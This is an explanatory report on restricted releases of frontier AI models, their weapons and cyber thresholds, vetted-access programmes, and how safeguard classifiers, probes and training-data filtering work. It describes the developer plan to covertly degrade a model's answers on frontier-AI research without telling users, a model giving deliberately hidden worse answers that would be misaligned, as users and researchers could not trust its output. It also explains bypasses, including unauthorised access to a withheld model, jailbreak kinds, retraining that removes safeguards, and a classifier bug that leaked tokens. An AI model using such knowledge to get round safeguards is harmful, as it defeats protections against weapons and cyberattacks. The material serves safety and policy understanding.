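# Restricted releases of frontier AI models, and how their biology, chemistry and cyber safeguards are bypassed after launch

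## What is a capability-restricted release, and why biology, chemistry and cyber?

In a capability-restricted release, an AI developer releases a model but blocks some or all users from using certain abilities it has, or reduces those abilities during training. Since 2025, developers have released their strongest models this way, mainly to keep people from using them to make biological or chemical weapons or to break into computer systems.

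On 9 June 2026, for example, Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, launched the same underlying model as both Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anyone could use Fable 5, but a filter caught requests that touched on hacking or on most of biology and chemistry, and an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered them instead. Mythos 5 came without the cyber filter, and Anthropic gave it only to vetted organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for people who defend critical software and infrastructure. In Anthropic's own cyber tests, with the filter set to block requests outright, Fable 5 made no progress, though nobody in those tests tried to evade the filter. Outside the filtered topics, users got practically the whole model, and more than 95% of early sessions involved no switch to Opus 4.8.

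*Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had at first judged models of this class too dangerous for general release. The company changed course in under three months because it believed its filters had become good enough. By then OpenAI had a similar arrangement, with unrestricted cyber access only for vetted researchers and partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. Anthropic suspended both models later in June, for about three weeks, after Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards.

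### The basic terms

A *safeguard* is any measure meant to stop a user from getting dangerous help from a model. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, limit who has access, and monitor how people use the model. The filter on Fable 5 is a *classifier*, a separate, usually smaller AI system that scans requests or answers and blocks those it labels dangerous. *Fallback* means sending a blocked request to a weaker model instead of refusing it.

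A *bypass* is any way past a safeguard, including getting hold of access meant for somebody else. A *jailbreak* is a bypass that works by prompting the model in an unusual way. A *narrow jailbreak* unblocks one or a few harmful requests, while a *universal jailbreak* is a single technique that unblocks a wide range of them within a domain, so an attacker can work through a long project without finding a new technique at each step. Developers look for both kinds by *red-teaming*, in which they or outsiders they invite attack the safeguards. Anthropic also uses the word for tests of a model's ability rather than its safeguards, in which panels of scientists try to get dangerous help from a model with its safeguards off.

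*Uplift* is how much further a person gets with the model than with the other tools available to them, such as a search engine. Measuring it requires a comparison group without the model. A system card is the test report that a developer publishes with a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes a trial in which seven chemists with PhDs had access to the model and three others had only the internet. Outside experts graded their work on novel chemical agents, and Anthropic reports significant uplift over the internet-only group. With only ten participants, the trial is weak evidence of how large the effect is.

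Knowledge is *dual use* when it can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. Anthropic's example is the adeno-associated virus, whose shell carries gene therapies into the body. Without being trained for the task, Mythos-class models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of that shell better than AI systems built specially for proteins. A company developing therapies wants this ability, and so might someone designing a dangerous virus. Developers address this problem with *trusted access* programmes, which give vetted users a version of the model with fewer restrictions. These programmes can be specific to a field. For example, Anthropic's planned programme for biologists would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones.

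### Why these three domains

AI models can help people do many harmful things, and most of them never lead to a special release. OpenAI has spelled out how it picks the exceptions. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, a capability becomes a "tracked category" if it meets five criteria:

- There is a plausible causal path from the capability to severe harm.
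- Evaluations can measure the capability.
- The harm is severe, which for OpenAI means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.
- The harm is new in its scale, its cost or the kind of person who could cause it, compared with what people could do with the tools of about 2021.
- The harm is immediate, or nobody has a feasible way to undo it.

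OpenAI tracks biology and chemistry as one category and cybersecurity as another. It also tracks AI self-improvement, but the High level of that category requires only tighter security around the model, not safeguards against misuse by customers. OpenAI's concern there is that research could speed up faster than anyone can oversee, so ordinary users face no restrictions. Nuclear and radiological threats are on a lower "research" list. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to align its practices with Californian and EU rules, does group them with chemical and biological risks, but none of the new classifiers on Fable 5 targets nuclear topics.

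Chemistry is included partly because it is grouped with biology. OpenAI considers biological threats potentially more severe, so it prioritizes biological evaluations and uses them as the indicator for the whole category. That priority is based on the severity of the worst case and is little guide to where models help most. In Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5, the chemistry experts rated the uplift at or near specialist level, higher than the median rating from the biologists.

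Expertise is scarce in all three domains. If malicious groups fail to build weapons mainly because they cannot recruit an expert, a model that can supply that expertise removes the obstacle for all of them at once. How far a model can replace a specialist has to be tested, and the most striking evidence in the June system card comes from a defensive exercise. Anthropic paired six biologists with people skilled at using AI and gave each pair 16 hours to design a way to protect crops against a hypothetical engineered fungus. Three pairs had a specialist in plant disease and three had a general microbiologist. Two of the three generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders guessed that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

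Anthropic concluded that access to Mythos 5 had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. That is a strong conclusion to draw from six teams, and the exercise produced only written plans. Other findings in the same document count against it. Mythos 5 was poor at open-ended ideas and at recovering from serious errors. It also presented invented numbers as confidently as those it had looked up, and a user could tell them apart only by deriving them again. The chemistry plans ran into physical and scaling problems that the model could not solve. A novice would struggle to catch such mistakes, and Anthropic found that the model helped users more when they already knew more.

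The evidence on expertise is firmer in cybersecurity, because a computer can carry out the attack as well as plan it. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, spent five months building a simulated company network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, OpenAI's model broke in on all 12 attempts, and the median run took about 15 hours and cost $168. The institute tested the model without the public version's cyber guardrails, so the result describes the underlying model rather than what an ordinary customer can get from it. Restricted releases are meant to create that difference.

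Developers could in principle avoid the problem by making models ignorant of all three fields, but the knowledge is dual-use, so removing it would also make the models less useful for legitimate work. People who repair software, for example, routinely find flaws and prove that someone could exploit them, and a criminal could use the same findings to attack. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* gives OpenAI's figures for a model it built for this repair work and released to a small group of vetted customers in November 2026. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated as high severity. They also developed working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown.

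### The thresholds that trigger restrictions

OpenAI and Anthropic both tie their restrictions to written thresholds. Each company describes how a model could lead to a catastrophe, sets the level of ability at which that would become possible, and tests each new model against that level. Anthropic ran its human trials for weapons risk on a version of Mythos 5 without the usual safeguards, to learn what the model could do if they failed. Each company then judges the results itself. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations that the leadership can accept or reject, with oversight from a board committee. At Anthropic, an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer decides.

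The definitions below come from OpenAI's April 2025 framework and its Anthropic counterpart, version 3.3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy. A zero-day exploit is a working attack on a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.

| Threshold | Definition |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: High, biological and chemical | The model gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background), enough for them to create known biological or chemical threats. The baseline is unlimited access to the tools of 2021. |
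| OpenAI: Critical, biological and chemical | The model can enable an expert to develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", comparable to a new agent in the top danger class of the US Centers for Disease Control. Or, connected to tools and equipment, it can take a regulated or novel biological threat through the full cycle of engineering and/or synthesis with no human stepping in. |
| OpenAI: High, cybersecurity | The model removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, either by automating them end to end against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities. |
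| OpenAI: Critical, cybersecurity | With tools, the model can find and build working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" in many hardened, real-world critical systems with no human stepping in. Or, given only a high-level goal, it can devise and carry out novel end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. |
| Anthropic: CB-1 | The model can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to create or obtain chemical or biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages", and to deploy them. |
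| Anthropic: CB-2 | The model can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing novel weapons of catastrophic potential. A well-resourced team using it could design and deploy an agent from end to end, where it would otherwise have to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists. |

OpenAI's High threshold and Anthropic's CB-1 threshold cover roughly the same risk, that a model helps a beginner make a known weapon. OpenAI's Critical and Anthropic's CB-2 both concern capable people making new weapons, but the companies define them differently. OpenAI's definition depends on how severe the result would be, or on whether the model could do the work alone. Anthropic's depends on whether the model can replace a particular kind of person. A model could plausibly meet one definition but not the other.

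A High rating requires OpenAI to have safeguards against misuse in place before it releases the model. A Critical rating requires safeguards during development as well. As of April 2025, OpenAI had not written a standard for Critical safeguards, and it committed to halting further development of any such model until it had. For a model it treats as CB-1, Anthropic uses real-time classifiers, controls on who may be exempt from them, rewards for reporting jailbreaks, and protection against theft of the model.

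Neither company waits for proof that a model has crossed a capability threshold before restricting it. Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident whether a model passes CB-1, so it treats Mythos 5 as if it does. It also restricts abilities that fall short of a threshold. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, though it called this judgment much less clear than for earlier models, and still put the broad new biology classifiers on Fable 5 because it thought the model could already improve an expert team's chances of developing a novel weapon.

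### From GPT-2 to the current models

The practice of holding a model back is older than these thresholds. According to Techzine, OpenAI announced in 2019 that its text generator GPT-2 was too dangerous to release in full because it feared people would use it to mass-produce misinformation. The decision had little to do with weapons. OpenAI released the model in stages and made all of it available that November. The first precautionary designations for weapons risk came in 2025. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter package of security measures and weapons filters, because it could not rule out that the model needed them. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer, as High in biology and chemistry, without definitive evidence that it could help a novice enough to meet that threshold. Three months earlier,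 OpenAI had still maintained that even its most advanced models were not capable enough to pose severe risks.

OpenAI's cybersecurity ratings have since risen from High, the level it assigned to GPT-5.6 Sol, to Critical. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a coming model, and that it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it designated Astra as Critical, the first of its models to receive that rating. GPT-6 Cyber followed, and then GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, released on 17 November. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's ratings for these two models as Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry.

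The biology rating has not changed. thezvi doubts that the GPT-6.2 models deserve a Critical rating in biology, but is not certain. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an independent assessment, found mixed changes from earlier models and no clear increase in biological capability.

Anthropic's models have likewise stayed between its two weapons thresholds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, treats the model as CB-1 but not CB-2. In November, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, again one model in two versions, with Mythos open only to verified organisations (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anthropic again decided that CB-2 did not apply. Thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* reports that most participants in Anthropic's exercises felt they could not have finished in 16 hours without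 the model, but no team's report has so far scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. This time a team of experts in the relevant field wrote the best report, so the generalists' win in June looks less like a general pattern.

Anthropic says Mythos 5.2 does not meet its separate cyber threshold, Tier 2, which covers models that can run whole operations autonomously and develop novel offensive capabilities while doing so. thezvi agrees with the CB-2 decision but objects that in both fields, scores rise with each model and Anthropic finds that they have not risen enough, without having made clear what score would have been enough.

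## In what ways have developers withheld or weakened dangerous capabilities?

A developer that considers a model too dangerous to release as it is can withhold the model entirely, or release it with filters on dangerous topics and lift them for vetted users. It can also try to train the model never to become good at dangerous tasks. Anthropic tried all of these approaches between April and October 2026, sometimes using several on the same model, so most of the leading cases come from one company.

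### Withholding the whole model

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model showed that AI could now outdo all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. Within a few weeks, the company had used it to find thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. Another was in FFmpeg, which many programs use to process video, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The model found nearly all of these flaws without human guidance.

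At launch, Anthropic gave access to eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It expected them to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source code, and to run penetration tests, which are attacks on a system with its owner's permission. It offered up to $100 million in usage credits for this work. Nobody else could use the model, although most of its capabilities had nothing to do with hacking.

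Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos-class model for two reasons. First, it expected comparable models to spread soon, possibly to developers less committed to safety, and it wanted defenders to fix important software before then. Second, it had no safeguards that it trusted to detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. It planned to test new safeguards on a less capable model before using them on a Mythos-class one.

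*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing". But Mozilla announced the same week that it had used the model to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, so the publicity had at least some basis.

Keeping the model to so few organisations also limited the good it could do. In Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks complains that a capability only 200 organisations have barely helps the industry as a whole. By then Anthropic had expanded the programme from about 50 organisations to roughly 200 in more than 15 countries. Organisations had spent two months lobbying for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Anthropic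 justified the expansion partly by the partners' reach, estimating that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A patch from Mozilla or Microsoft also protects people who never use the model. Boehm's complaint is stronger for companies that write their own software, because nobody else will look for flaws in it.

The restriction failed on the first day. On 21 April, Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private Discord chat for gathering information on unreleased AI models had been using Mythos Preview since its announcement. In Quiroz-Gutierrez's retelling, one member was an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed where the model was located using leaked information about the company's past practices. They didn't need a jailbreak because they had obtained access meant for someone else.

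The evidence that the group gained access to the model is fairly good, though the published accounts rely on Bloomberg's reporting. According to The Next Web, the group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside vendor's environment, and said it had no evidence of an effect on its own systems. The group reportedly did not use the model for attacks. David Lindner, security chief at Contrast Security, thought a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He also concluded that China must already have the model, arguing only that if a random online forum could get in, China could too.

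### One model in two tiers

In June, Anthropic moved from withholding its strongest model to filtering it. The launch post for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lists three areas in which the classifiers trigger the switch to Claude Opus 4.8:

- **Cybersecurity.** The classifiers cover the exploitation of software flaws and also the other stages of an attack, such as scouting a target and moving through its network.
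- **Biology and chemistry.** On earlier models, Anthropic had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to bioweapons. On Fable 5 it blocked most requests in both fields, to cover well-resourced groups as well.
- **Distillation.** This means training a rival model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic's concern was that somebody could copy Fable 5's abilities into a model and then release it without safeguards.

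Users get a notice whenever the switch happens. Anthropic admitted that the filters were too broad and would catch harmless requests, but said it preferred to release the model soon with crude filters rather than wait for precise ones. Under 5% of sessions involve a switch, but that is an average over all users, most of whom do not work in these fields, and a molecular biologist could expect to be switched away from Fable 5 for much of the working day.

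For cyber work, the filter in effect gives the public an older model. Anthropic found that Fable 5 with its classifiers on performed about as well as Opus 4.8. iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* gives scores on ExploitBench, which tests how far a model gets in exploiting flaws, here in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Mythos 5 scored 10.75, Opus 4.8 scored 5.56 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 4.44. Members of the public who ask Fable 5 for this kind of help therefore get a model that scores about half as high as Mythos 5, but still higher than GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 has its own cyber safeguards, which matter because the model is still dangerous without them.

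thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, defends the arrangement against users who found it annoying. Anthropic was never going to give them Mythos, so without Fable they would have been using Opus all of the time instead of 5% of the time. This seems right as far as the filters go. Fable 5 did come with another condition, though. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, including that of business customers, who could opt out of retention on earlier models. It says it needs the data to catch attacks spread over many requests and to reduce false alarms, and that it will not train models on it.

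#### The hidden restriction on AI research

Anthropic described one more restriction on page 13 of the system card. If a request seemed to be about developing frontier language models, Anthropic would make Fable 5's answers worse, and the change would "not be visible to the user". Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* suggests that the company was worried about rivals, especially in China, using Claude to build competing models.

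According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the restriction applied to work such as designing the systems for a model's initial training or the chips to run it on. The article also reports that Anthropic could alter the user's prompt, steer the model's internal activity, or retrain a small part of the model to be less useful for such tasks.

Researchers were furious about the plan. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, called it "appalling", and Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, called it "shockingly hostile". They objected mainly to the secrecy. An academic testing the model's abilities would unknowingly be measuring the degraded version, and any poor answer might be deliberate. Anthropic backed down late the next evening. It now handles requests about frontier AI development as it does those about hacking, by visibly switching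 to Opus 4.8.

Secrecy has some use in a safeguard, since a person who sees that a request was blocked knows to try something else. But it works only if users, including honest ones, cannot tell sabotaged answers from ordinary bad ones. The change also did not address a second objection, made in DeepLearning.AI's article, that a company should not stop customers from using its product to build competing products, even if it does so openly. thezvi thinks Anthropic has legitimate reasons to keep others from using these models for frontier development. The restriction clearly benefits Anthropic commercially, while any commercial benefit from the biology filter is less clear.

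### Vetted access

Developers that restrict the public version of a model must also decide who gets the less restricted version. Anthropic at first chose the partners itself. OpenAI has its own vetting programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, so it was restricting its models in much the same way, despite Altman's misgivings about Anthropic's publicity.

In April, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.7 with new filters that blocked high-risk hacking requests, and opened a formal programme through which security professionals could apply to have the blocks reduced. At first the programme offered one level of access and covered only Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October, Anthropic added Mythos, a stronger model, and divided the programme into three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the tiers as follows.

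| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming and ranking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, developing exploits and offensive tools | Organisations only | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks, and research into the most severe techniques | Organisations only | Up to 25 |

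An individual researcher can get Defense Access with a government-issued photo ID, possibly a live selfie, and a description of the work. For the higher Red Team tier, a company's in-house red team must show that it has a real security programme, that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance, and that its members have relevant certificates or a record of such work. Applicants for Specialized Access must also list what they cannot do in the Red Team tier, and Anthropic reviews their applications together with the US government. Anthropic moved the existing Glasswing partners into Specialized Access.

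Anthropic bars all users from activities such as the mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working), damage in the physical world, extortion and election interference. It also prohibits any request with a stated malicious intent. It warns approved users that they may still run into refusals and blocks on work their tier allows.

Many of the rules concern the user's own security. Organisations must confirm that they replace their API keys at least every seven days. In the upper tiers, they must also run background checks and control the devices their staff use. A security firm needs separate approval to use the model on behalf of clients, and the clients may not prompt it or see its raw output. Anthropic does not present these rules as a response to the Discord group, but they address the same problem, which is that vetting someone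 achieves little if others can use their access.

Anthropic also shares the model's abilities without giving users direct access to it. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Anthropic argues that direct access poses the greatest risk because a malicious user can try to steer the model. Since August, Enterprise customers have been able to have Mythos 5 scan their code. They receive a list of flaws, each with a severity rating and a suggested fix, but cannot prompt Mythos 5 to write an exploit. For help with repairs, they must use a model they already have access to, and a human must approve every patch. Anthropic is working with security companies to build Mythos 5 into their products in the same way.

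This is a sensible compromise, but a person could still scan a widely used program to attack others who run it. Anthropic says the tool is for code the customer owns, so its safety partly depends on customers respecting that condition.

### Removing the capability itself

All of these arrangements leave the model's dangerous abilities intact and restrict who can use them. The alternative is to remove or weaken the abilities themselves. In its launch post for Opus 4.7, Anthropic said that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, meaning that it tried to lower them without lowering the others. It gave no figure for the effect. Opus 4.7 was worse at hacking than Mythos Preview, but it was also less capable overall, so the comparison is only weak evidence that the training worked. Anthropic evidently did not want to rely on the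 training alone, since it released Opus 4.7 with blocking filters as well.

A milder approach is to avoid training the model in the dangerous skill. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, a later model, Anthropic describes it as "not specifically trained for cyber tasks" and attributes any cyber skill it has to general improvement. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, thinks the model is weaker at cyber offence and biological threats partly because Anthropic avoided the relevant training, even though it matches Fable 5 on many other evaluations. If so, developers have some control over which abilities a model develops. But Anthropic's explanation also implies that a model will gain some hacking skill as it improves generally.

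The best public evidence on removing capabilities comes from biology, where the dangerous ability depends more on knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model stays ignorant of a subject if its developers remove the relevant texts before training. They focused on open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so anyone can download and change them. Developers can train such models to refuse dangerous requests, but earlier research had repeatedly found that a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, undo such safeguards.

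The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Each model saw 550 billion tokens, or fragments of text. The filter had two stages:

1. A program checked every document against a list of suspicious terms, which another AI model had drawn up from 24,453 biology documents. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stayed in the training data. About 91% of the documents passed at this point.
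2. A small classifier read the remaining documents and removed those it judged to contain the unwanted knowledge. It could tell, for instance, whether a text that mentioned pathogens was about anything dangerous.

Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The researchers also tried a stricter version that skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list had caught. That came to 8.42% of the documents in the main part of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. A milder version used the strict filter in the main part but added the classifier in the final phase, where it removed 4.96%.

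The researchers tested the filtered models with multiple-choice questions about biology that is harmless in itself but related to biological threats. The models did poorly on these questions but lost no performance on unrelated subjects. The researchers then simulated an attack by training the models further on texts related to biological threats. The filtered models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with the best earlier safeguards could withstand.

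That is a large improvement, but 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the models' original training data, so the result does not show that a determined attacker would fail with more text. The models were also weak. The researchers trained the unfiltered one only until it answered half of the questions correctly, and guessing would get a quarter of them right. Results from models this small cannot show whether a frontier model could work out the missing knowledge from everything else it has learned.

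Filtering did not stop models from using the missing information when the researchers put it into the prompt, as a search tool would. Circuit breaking, which trains a model so that its internal processing becomes scrambled when it handles harmful material, helped against this. But none of the defences they tried, alone or combined, withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information.

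### What a jailbreak can recover

What an attacker gains by defeating these measures varies widely. Fable 5 is Mythos 5 behind filters, so a universal jailbreak for cyber requests would give a member of the public roughly what Anthropic reserves for its vetted partners, and a narrow one would give part of it. Anthropic thinks universal jailbreaks are probably impossible to rule out entirely, and aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch people using them.

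Outsiders could not jailbreak Mythos Preview because they had no way to prompt it. They first had to gain entry, as the Discord group did, and then they had access to the whole model. With vetted access, someone may obtain an account under false pretences or borrow one, and a person with a genuine Defense Access account may try to jailbreak the remaining safeguards. Tools that return only patches and findings are better protected against jailbreaks because their users cannot prompt the model directly.

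A jailbreak cannot extract information that a model never learned. An attacker has to find the dangerous information elsewhere and supply it in a prompt or through retraining. This puts the defender in a much better position, because the people who most need the model's help are those who could not find or understand the information themselves. However, a model that can search the internet may find it for them, so filtering training data protects less when the dangerous material is already online.

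Developers probably can't remove cyber abilities by deleting training data. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking skills to its strength in coding and reasoning, which customers pay for. A developer can delete documents about pathogens and still have a good programming assistant, but deleting what makes a model good at finding bugs would probably make it a worse programmer. Deleting data also removes the ability for legitimate users. Anthropic can lift Fable 5's biology filter for a vaccine researcher, but a model that never learned virology would need new training before it could help her.

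Filters and access rules only work while the developer runs the model on its own computers. Somebody who downloads an open-weight model can leave out the classifiers, and the developer has no account to monitor or close. Changes made during training stay with the downloaded copy, at least until somebody retrains it.

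## How do the safeguards on a released model work?

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can check each request before, during and after the answer. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), each safeguard on Fable 5 is imperfect, but together they make the model very difficult to misuse. Using several safeguards together in this way is called *defence in depth*. OpenAI likewise says that "no single safeguard is sufficient against determined or adaptive misuse" (quoted in thezvi, *GPT-5.6*).

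### One request, from start to finish

Suppose somebody asks Fable 5 to write a working exploit for a flaw in a popular web server. The safeguards that apply depend first on the user's account. A vetted security company might have access to Mythos 5, which has no cyber filter. OpenAI also loosens its limits for vetted users, but its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that it still monitors them and blocks the most dangerous kinds of help. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, that model was trained to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk.

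On an ordinary account, an input classifier scores how likely a request is to be harmful, and the system blocks the request if the score is above a threshold set by the developer. This should catch a plain request for an exploit.

If the classifier misses the request, perhaps because the user has disguised its purpose, the model's training may still lead it to refuse. OpenAI measured how well this training works in biology without any other safeguards. On prompts in the most severe category, GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely 94.3% of the time, compared with 95.8% for GPT-5.5. On harmless prompts, it avoided needless refusals 98.9% of the time, compared with 91.7% for GPT-5.5.

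While the model writes its answer, an output classifier scores the text so far and can stop the answer partway through. The software around the classifier also has to work. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reports that in an early test of such a system, a programming error let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer.

Products handle blocked requests differently. Fable 5 falls back to a weaker model, which for biology requests had become Opus 5 by August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). OpenAI lets people in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool, retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. Fallback makes a block less annoying, but the strong model still answers any request the classifiers miss.

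The developer can still act after the conversation ends. When an account reaches a certain level of risk, OpenAI may examine it more closely using automated systems and, in some cases, human reviewers. OpenAI can then monitor the account more, block more of its requests, suggest that the user apply for trusted access, or suspend or ban the account. Many people use OpenAI's models through another company's app, so OpenAI lets such companies attach an identifier to each user's traffic. This allows OpenAI to act against one user without cutting off the whole app.

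### How developers build a classifier

Anthropic's method, which Sharma and colleagues described in January 2025, starts with a *constitution*, a set of plain-language rules about what to block and what to allow. Under the rules for a chemical-weapons classifier, for example, a model may explain the properties of household chemicals but may not help anyone purify restricted ones. The list of permitted topics is essential because it keeps the classifier from blocking everything that resembles chemistry.

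The researchers then turn the rules into training data:

1. A language model without refusal training writes questions on every topic in the constitution, along with harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. AI models vary these examples by translating them, rewording them and recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks. A model also invents new attacks, which the researchers add to the data.
3. The researchers mix in a large pool of harmless text, which outside contractors supplied, to reduce false alarms.
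4. They train an existing language model on all of this until it can label new text as harmful or harmless.

The main advantage is flexibility. Anthropic can train a classifier to recognise dangerous questions before customers have asked thousands of them. If the rules turn out to be wrong, the company can rewrite them and repeat the process, as it did in August 2026 to let Fable 5 answer more harmless biology questions.

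An output classifier is harder to train than an input classifier because it has to predict from an unfinished answer whether the whole answer will be harmful. Sharma and colleagues trained theirs to make this prediction after every token, and penalised the difference between each prediction and the correct label for the full answer. In real use, a single score above the threshold ends the answer. They therefore gradually changed the penalty during training, from one based on the score at each token to one based only on the highest score so far, and completed the change by three quarters of the way through. Starting with the highest score would have made training unstable.

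#### Setting the threshold

A classifier produces a score, and the developer decides how high it must be to trigger a block. A low threshold catches more dangerous requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for their input and output classifiers and chose the one that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false alarms within fixed limits. On longer exchanges from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, the classifiers could raise the refusal rate for harmless requests by at most 0.5 percentage points. The whole system could wrongly refuse at most 5% of single questions from the same collection.

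These choices greatly affect how often a model refuses requests. An early classifier prototype, set up to be as hard to jailbreak as possible, refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which was too much for a commercial product. For a later version, the developers listed many more permitted topics, reset the thresholds and used a smaller model as the classifier. This version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model it guarded.

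The 0.38 figure represents about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and it applies to a classifier that covers only chemical weapons. When the researchers used the improved method with the prototype's broader rules, which also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%. As with Fable 5, the effect on specialists is larger than the average.

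### Making the checks cheaper

A developer has to pay to run its classifiers on every request, including the vast majority that are harmless. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a much cheaper design that Anthropic had found by January 2026.

The older output classifier processed only the answer, and some answers look harmless without the question. The researchers first replaced the separate input and output checks with an *exchange classifier*, which processes the question together with the answer as it is generated. It used about 50% more compute than the older pair.

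Putting a smaller classifier in front of the larger one reduced the compute needed. The small classifier checked all traffic and passed about 10% of it to the larger one. It could raise many false alarms because it never blocked anyone itself. This version used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, but a newer model in the second stage alone accounted for a threefold saving, so the two-stage design explains only part of the reduction.

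Finally, they replaced the small classifier with a *linear probe*. As a language model processes text, it produces activations, large sets of numbers that represent its internal state. A probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful. The model has to compute its activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the researchers estimate that a probe on the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier.

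A probe this simple needs careful training. One odd token can make its score jump, so the researchers averaged the score over 16 tokens. In training, they also gave more weight to the points where the probe's score for harm was highest. This helps because a dangerous answer and a safe one may open with the same harmless sentence. If every point counted equally, training would push the probe towards a score of 50% on that sentence. With the weighting, the probe can score the opening as harmless and give a high score only once the dangerous part begins.

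In the final system, the probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. Anthropic ran it in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. The designs compare as follows.

| Design | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
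| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a large one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a large classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

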